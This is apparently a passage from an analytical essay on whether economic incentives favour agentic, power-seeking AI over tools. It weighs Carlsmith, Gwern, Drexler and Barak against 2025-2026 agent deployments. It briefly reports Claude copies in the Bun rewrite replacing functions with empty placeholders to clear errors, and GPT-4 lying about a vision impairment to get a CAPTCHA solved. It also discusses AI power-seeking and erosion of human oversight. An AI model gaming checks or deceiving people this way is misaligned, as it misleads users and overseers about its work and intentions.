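Katja Grace (2022) argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that markets may well reward systems that pursue goals, but perhaps not in the way that leads a system to want control of everything. She imagines AI that tries to make Walmart as profitable as possible. It plans strategically and forecasts the market, but it doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way. Employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's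 success in unforeseen ways, and buyers of AI may feel the same. If it were capable enough, Grace's Walmart system would support the incentives premise while posing little of the danger that the premise is supposed to lead to. However, she expects buyers to choose more agency than is good for society, since other people will bear some of the harm.

In the second essay of a later series, *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith says he had left the link between goals and power-seeking too vague. He now sets out conditions for the behaviour that worries him. A system's plans must drive what it does, and it must stick to them. The plans it considers must include ways to gain power. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for power to help bring them about, and it must judge seeking power better, all things considered, than its best alternative. He thinks existing AI agents already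 meet many of these conditions, but he is much less certain about the last one, even for superintelligent agents.

The modular chief executive meets only some of them clearly. Its plans determine what the company does, and the focus on long-term earnings gives it a long horizon. But it will grab power illicitly only if the generator produces a plan to do so and the approval predictor lets that plan through. This is most likely when human judges would misunderstand the plan.

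Bounded agents therefore matter most to a different premise, that safe APS systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task has little time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith thinks short horizons might well make systems safer, but doubts that developers can rely on them. People want help with long projects, such as running factories and pursuing political aims. Developers who select systems for good results have limited control over the goals those systems end up with, although a short horizon may be easier to check for than most traits. A very capable system can also do a lot of harm in a short time.

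Specialisation offers similar, partial protection. An APS system that excels at one kind of scientific research, but not at hacking, persuasion or military strategy, seems much less dangerous and about as useful for curing cancer. But general systems can adapt when a factory changes its product, and one assistant is easier to manage than separate ones for email, scheduling and travel. Some narrow skills, such as hacking or designing viruses, are also dangerous on their own. The success of general training weakens this protection further, because a research agent built on a general model may retain the model's skills in hacking and persuasion.

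Halving Carlsmith's 40% credence in this premise would cut his estimate of the total risk from 5.1% to about 2.6%. Halving his 80% credence in the incentives premise would have the same effect, so a critic loses nothing by arguing against this premise instead. But the critic can't count the same agents against both premises. If short-lived, specialised planners count as APS systems, their popularity confirms the incentives premise, and their harmlessness is a reason to lower the 40%. If they don't count, their popularity is some evidence against the incentives premise, but the 40% then applies only to the more dangerous systems that remain.

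## Gwern's argument that agents outcompete tools

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, published *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* in 2016, before Drexler's and Carlsmith's reports. In it, Gwern challenged Karnofsky's picture of software that displays a route and leaves the driving to a person, and predicted that people who used agents would outcompete people who used tools. Gwern argued that agents would be worth more because they deliver results instead of advice, and that the freedom to act would also make them better at learning and reasoning.

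Gwern has since revised the essay, which now lists Drexler's report as an argument for the other side. Carlsmith cites the essay to support his claim that planning is useful. It is a reply to the tool-AI objection because it disputes the prediction that developers and buyers will prefer tools.

### Results instead of advice

Gwern treats most tools as substitutes for agents that people would rather have. For example, someone who asks for directions wants to arrive and would happily skip the driving, and someone who asks which share to buy wants the profit. Gwern expects agents to outcompete tools unless the agents are "considerably worse".

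One of Gwern's examples is YouTube, whose recommender used to predict which video a viewer would watch next. YouTube then moved to REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning method, to account for how each recommendation would affect what the viewer did later. In a 2019 talk that Gwern quotes, the lead researcher called this the "largest single launch improvement in YouTube for two years". The viewer still chose what to click, so YouTube had made its tool more like an agent without removing the human in the loop.

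Removing the human can bring a further gain in speed. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the size of the gain when only part of a process gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/k)

Here r is the share of the original time that goes to human review, and k is how many times faster everything else becomes. Suppose a job takes ten hours, one of them for review. If AI does the other nine hours of work 100 times faster, that work takes 5.4 minutes and the whole job takes 65.4 minutes, which is only 9.2 times faster than before. Even if the AI worked instantly, the hour of review would limit the speedup to ten times. In Gwern's own example, a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, so speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed.

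Dropping the reviewer becomes more rewarding as the AI improves. At the start, skipping review would have saved a tenth of the time. Once the AI is 100 times faster, skipping review makes the job another 12 times faster. A company might accept an AI reviewer with worse judgement for a gain that large.

Gwern also doubts that reviewers catch enough mistakes to justify the delay. People who only supervise lose their skills, like drivers who follow GPS directions, and may cause more errors than they correct. Gwern points out that human error causes most airline accidents, but this is weak evidence because accident figures leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

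When the trading firm Knight Capital's software went wrong, losses mounted before people could work out the problem and step in. Gwern finds this unsurprising, since no firm in that business could stay profitable with many people involved in its trading decisions. The case illustrates both sides of the argument, because competition had pushed the firm to automate, but the losses showed the risk of doing so without human supervision. Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the risk of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the competitive pressure to adopt them to remain.

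### Supervising from outside the loop

Amdahl's law counts only the steps that the rest of the work has to wait for. In chapter 24 of his report, Drexler argues that people can supervise AI research without adding such steps. He distinguishes participation, which means working inside the research loop, from guidance and monitoring. Those who guide the research set its objectives and judge its results. Those who monitor it watch things like the flow of information, the use of resources and the abilities of finished components, so that they can intervene. Neither group has to delay the research, so a laboratory could bring r in the formula close to zero and still keep both.

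Drexler's answer has merit, but distant supervision gets harder as the research loop speeds up. If research runs 100 times faster, a monitor who needs a day to notice a problem lets through what used to be 100 days of work. Drexler also limits the argument to basic research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, and excludes applications that act directly on the world.

The chapter gives even less evidence that research will proceed without planners. Once people stop choosing the experiments and allocating the computing time, something else has to do it. A system that does this by comparing expected results is a planner by Carlsmith's definition, however well people supervise it. AI companies want systems that do research. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, saw it as the automated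 research intern he had been waiting for.

In chapter 27, Drexler considers decisions that affect the world. He expects AI to take over tactical decisions, such as those in missile defence and high-frequency trading, where a slow response loses. Quality matters more than speed in a strategic plan that runs for years. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for leaders to choose among. Even a strategy for fast action can be made slowly. American officials, for example, have planned and revised their nuclear strategy over decades, though it provides for a swift counterstrike. Drexler concludes that if leaders gave up strategic control, their risks would grow while the benefits shrank, and he expects them to keep control unless someone forces them out.

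Amdahl's law supports him here. Suppose a merger takes 180 days, including one day for the board to decide. If AI does the other 179 days of work 100 times faster, the merger takes about 2.8 days, which is 65 times faster. The board's day is now more than a third of the total, but few rivals could exploit a one-day delay.

This is a stronger objection to strategic awareness than to agentic planning. The pressure for speed is greatest in jobs like missile defence, where the system needs to predict trajectories and can ignore politics. Understanding power would be most useful to an AI system in slower decisions, which people have time to make themselves.

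Drexler's division leaves a gap, though, because he says that leaders could approve strategies that allow "great flexibility" in extraordinary circumstances. An AI system with that much latitude in a cyberwar would be planning for itself, and would plan better with a good model of how the enemy would respond. Humans can also gradually lose control when there are too many decisions to oversee, even if none is urgent. Gwern's example is the US Air Force, which struggled to hire and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, while operational pressure was slowly pushing those pilots to approve decisions without real review. A large company makes thousands of decisions about prices, hiring and contracts, which are too many for its leaders to handle and too broad to count as tactical.

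### Whether agency makes a system smarter

The other half of Gwern's argument begins with what Gwern calls a "trivial proof". An agent can do everything a tool can do, because it can restrict itself to giving answers. The best agent must therefore do at least as well as the best tool:

best result over all agents ≥ best result over all tools.

Gwern makes his argument conditional on the agent having enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon to benefit from its exploration.

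Those conditions matter because the inequality compares the best possible systems, whereas a buyer gets whatever system training produces. The proof therefore doesn't show when agents will be reliable enough to buy. Suppose a tool earns its owner $10 million a year and an agent earns $12 million, but the agent has a 1% chance each year of a mistake that costs $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year, which makes the agent worth $7 million, less than the tool. An ideal agent would recognise the dangerous cases and leave them to a person, but a real one may not, and its owner may find out only after the loss.

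Gwern concedes that it also allows for a tie. To show that agents would be smarter, Gwern turns to active learning, in which a system chooses the data it learns from.

Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature, between 0 and 100 degrees, at which a compound melts, and each test shows only whether it melts at one temperature. If the chemist always tests the middle of the remaining range, each test halves that range, and seven tests narrow it to 100/2⁷ degrees, or about 0.8 of a degree. With temperatures picked at random, getting that close would take on the order of 100 tests, because few of them would land near the melting point. In general, locating a threshold to within a fraction ε of the range takes about log₂(1/ε) tests chosen by halving, but on the order of 1/ε random ones. For an accuracy of 0.1%, that means 10 tests against roughly 1,000.

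Few real problems are as tidy as the melting example. Gwern also cites adaptive experiments that improve on simple designs by 50% or more, which is valuable but a far smaller gain. The halving rule fits in a few lines of code, and a program that follows it chooses its own data but represents nothing beyond a temperature range.

The same problem affects much of Gwern's other evidence. Gwern's "actions" include a network's choices about which parts of its input to attend to, how long to compute and what to store in memory. They also include the choice of training examples, the size of each adjustment during training, and automated searches for better network designs. Many of these techniques improve performance, but a translation model that gives some words more weight than others isn't carrying out a plan. Even a network that planned how to use its own computing time would not need strategic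 awareness to do so.

AlphaGo is better evidence that acting improves performance. Its networks first learned to predict human moves, which made it about as good as a professional. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it could explore positions that never appeared in human games. A program that has only studied expert games can play badly when an opponent makes moves too poor for any expert to have tried. Self-play exposes such weaknesses, but AlphaGo still had no knowledge of the world outside Go.

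Gwern applies the word "agent" most loosely to Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example of a tool. Gwern argues that Google doubtless runs constant experiments on its users to get them to use the product more, and that the routes change the traffic Google then measures. Gwern therefore calls Google Maps a "secret agent". But if Google's staff set the goals and decide which changes to keep, they do most of the planning, and the part that ranks routes can still be as much of a tool as Karnofsky thought.

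### Prediction does the heavy lifting

The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, but disagrees about where their intelligence comes from. Around the time of GPT-4, he described a language model as an "intelligence forklift". By his account, developers used 99.9% of the computing power behind a system like GPT-3.5 to train it to predict text. A little further training then turned it into a chatbot, and could equally turn it into an agent that trades shares. This division is practical, he argued, because developers can run trillions of training steps on a fixed collection of text, but not if the model has to act and wait for a reward at each step.

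Barak's reply weakens the claim that agency makes systems smarter, though Gwern might accept much of it. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but recommends it for learning to control complex things. A model that learns about the world from text and then learns to act through rewards fits both Barak's view and Gwern's.

Since 2024 developers have relied more heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards models for solving problems and completing tasks. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for that model, credits years of research and big bets on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Barak's 99.9% figure describes an earlier generation of models. Even for that generation, it measured computing power, not usefulness, and training that uses little computing power can still be essential to a model's usefulness.

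Barak's account also gives little reason to expect that companies won't build agents. If prediction is the expensive part, a company that has paid for a good predictor can turn it into an agent at little extra cost. People made this point to Barak at the time, citing AutoGPT, an early language agent. The low cost of conversion makes the incentives premise more plausible, even if agency adds nothing to intelligence.

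### What companies build and sell

By 2025 the leading AI companies were openly trying to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a 2025 book on AI risk, says this is because users want agents and investors are excited about them. It quotes a January 2025 blog post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft and Google also promoted agents at their 2025 conferences. These statements come from sellers, so they are better evidence of what companies expect customers to want than of what customers buy.

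AI products have since become more agentic, as Gwern argued they would. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms, update customer records, organise a calendar, and install and test software. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who had to approve every click would have to sit through those 40 minutes, and so would lose much of the benefit of handing over the task.

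A software project shows how Gwern's and Drexler's predictions can both come true. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, first spent about three hours discussing the conversion rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. He then set up loops in which one copy of Claude did a task, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once.

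Eleven days after the start, the new version passed Bun's full test suite on every platform, and Sumner merged it. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The team has fixed all 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) in the new version.

Full human review would have cancelled most of the gain. The change added about a million lines, and at an assumed 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, or about a working year, to read them all. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he mostly monitored the loops and changed Claude's instructions when something went wrong. Early on, the copies of Claude ran commands that interfered with one another's work. Later, some got rid of errors by replacing functions with empty placeholders. New instructions stopped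 both problems.

This is close to what Drexler means by guidance and monitoring. The individual jobs were bounded, AI reviewers checked the work, and a person made the final decision. But the copies of Claude also made and carried out plans, as Gwern would have expected. In *8th July 2026*, the programmer Willison (2026) calls the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", and much of that sophistication came from Sumner. He was also not a typical customer, since he worked at Anthropic and had early access to a new model.

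Agents do worse on work that is harder to check. The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. To do these tasks, a model has to gather context and use tools, as Epoch's staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the group's grading criteria. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

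AI review worked for Bun but might fail at Epoch. Bun's test suite contained more than a million checks that didn't depend on any model's opinion. A research plan has no such test, so a company that removes the human reviewer may get worse research. Gwern's prediction has an exception for agents that are considerably worse than tools, and for now that exception probably covers a good deal of professional work.

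Epoch's results are weaker evidence against Carlsmith's incentives premise, because that premise assumes that capable systems are feasible. A model's failure to plan a research project well enough is evidence about what developers can build in 2026, but an employer might still badly want a model that could do it.

Narrow systems also remain useful. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, helps biologists without carrying out any plans. Bun depends on a fuzzer, a program that runs software on many test inputs to find bugs. Sumner reports that it has run Bun's parsers 100 billion times. The fuzzer passes the bugs to Claude, which writes fixes for people to review. Claude had written only about 15 sets of fixes, so human review was not a bottleneck. Carlsmith expected such tools to flourish either way, so their success does not count against his premise.

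### Planning without strategic awareness

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is much stronger for agentic planning than for full APS systems. An AI system that updates customer records or translates a codebase has to make and revise plans, but it doesn't need to represent what would happen if it gained power. The underlying model may contain a lot of information about companies and governments that the system doesn't use in its plans.

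Advanced capability is less of an obstacle. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds that it still falls well behind people in important areas. A model with such uneven abilities could still meet Carlsmith's standard, which doesn't require breadth.

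Models have shown small signs of planning with some understanding of people. *Aren't AIs just tools?* recounts a test in which GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The model reasoned that it should not reveal it was a robot, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. It used a prediction about someone's reaction to get past an obstacle. That is far short of understanding what would happen if it had more computing power or resisted being turned off, but the same skill would be useful to a system that negotiates contracts or runs a political campaign. Customers would have a reason to pay for strategic awareness in those jobs, though Drexler expects people to keep the important choices in them for themselves.
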